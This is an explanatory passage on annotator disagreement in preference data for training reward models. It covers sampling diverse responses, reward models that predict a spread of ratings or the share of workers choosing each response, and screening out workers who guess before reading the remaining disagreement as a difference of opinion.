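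Recruiting a varied group of workers also achieves little if the responses they compare are all alike. In the research behind Community Alignment, only 15% of sets of four responses included at least one with traditional values when the responses were sampled in the ordinary way. Asking a model to write four responses that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

The most ambitious remedy is to train a reward model to predict disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had their model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. This made it better at telling comparisons that divide workers from those they agree on, by 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly trains a model to predict the share of workers who chose each response, so it needs several labels per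 comparison, which many datasets don't have.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) first removes labels that are logically inconsistent, then models the remaining differences. In its example, two workers prefer the same response, but one rates the rejected response "normal" and the other rates it "bad". Modeling such differences is useful for representing how strong a preference is, but it doesn't settle what to do when careful workers prefer different responses.

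A model of disagreement can also misclassify careless labels as differences of opinion. If 60% of labels favor response A, careful readers may be split 60 to 40, or they may all prefer A while workers read only one comparison in five and guess on the rest. The developer should therefore use comparisons with a clear answer to identify workers who guess before treating the remaining disagreement as a difference of opinion.
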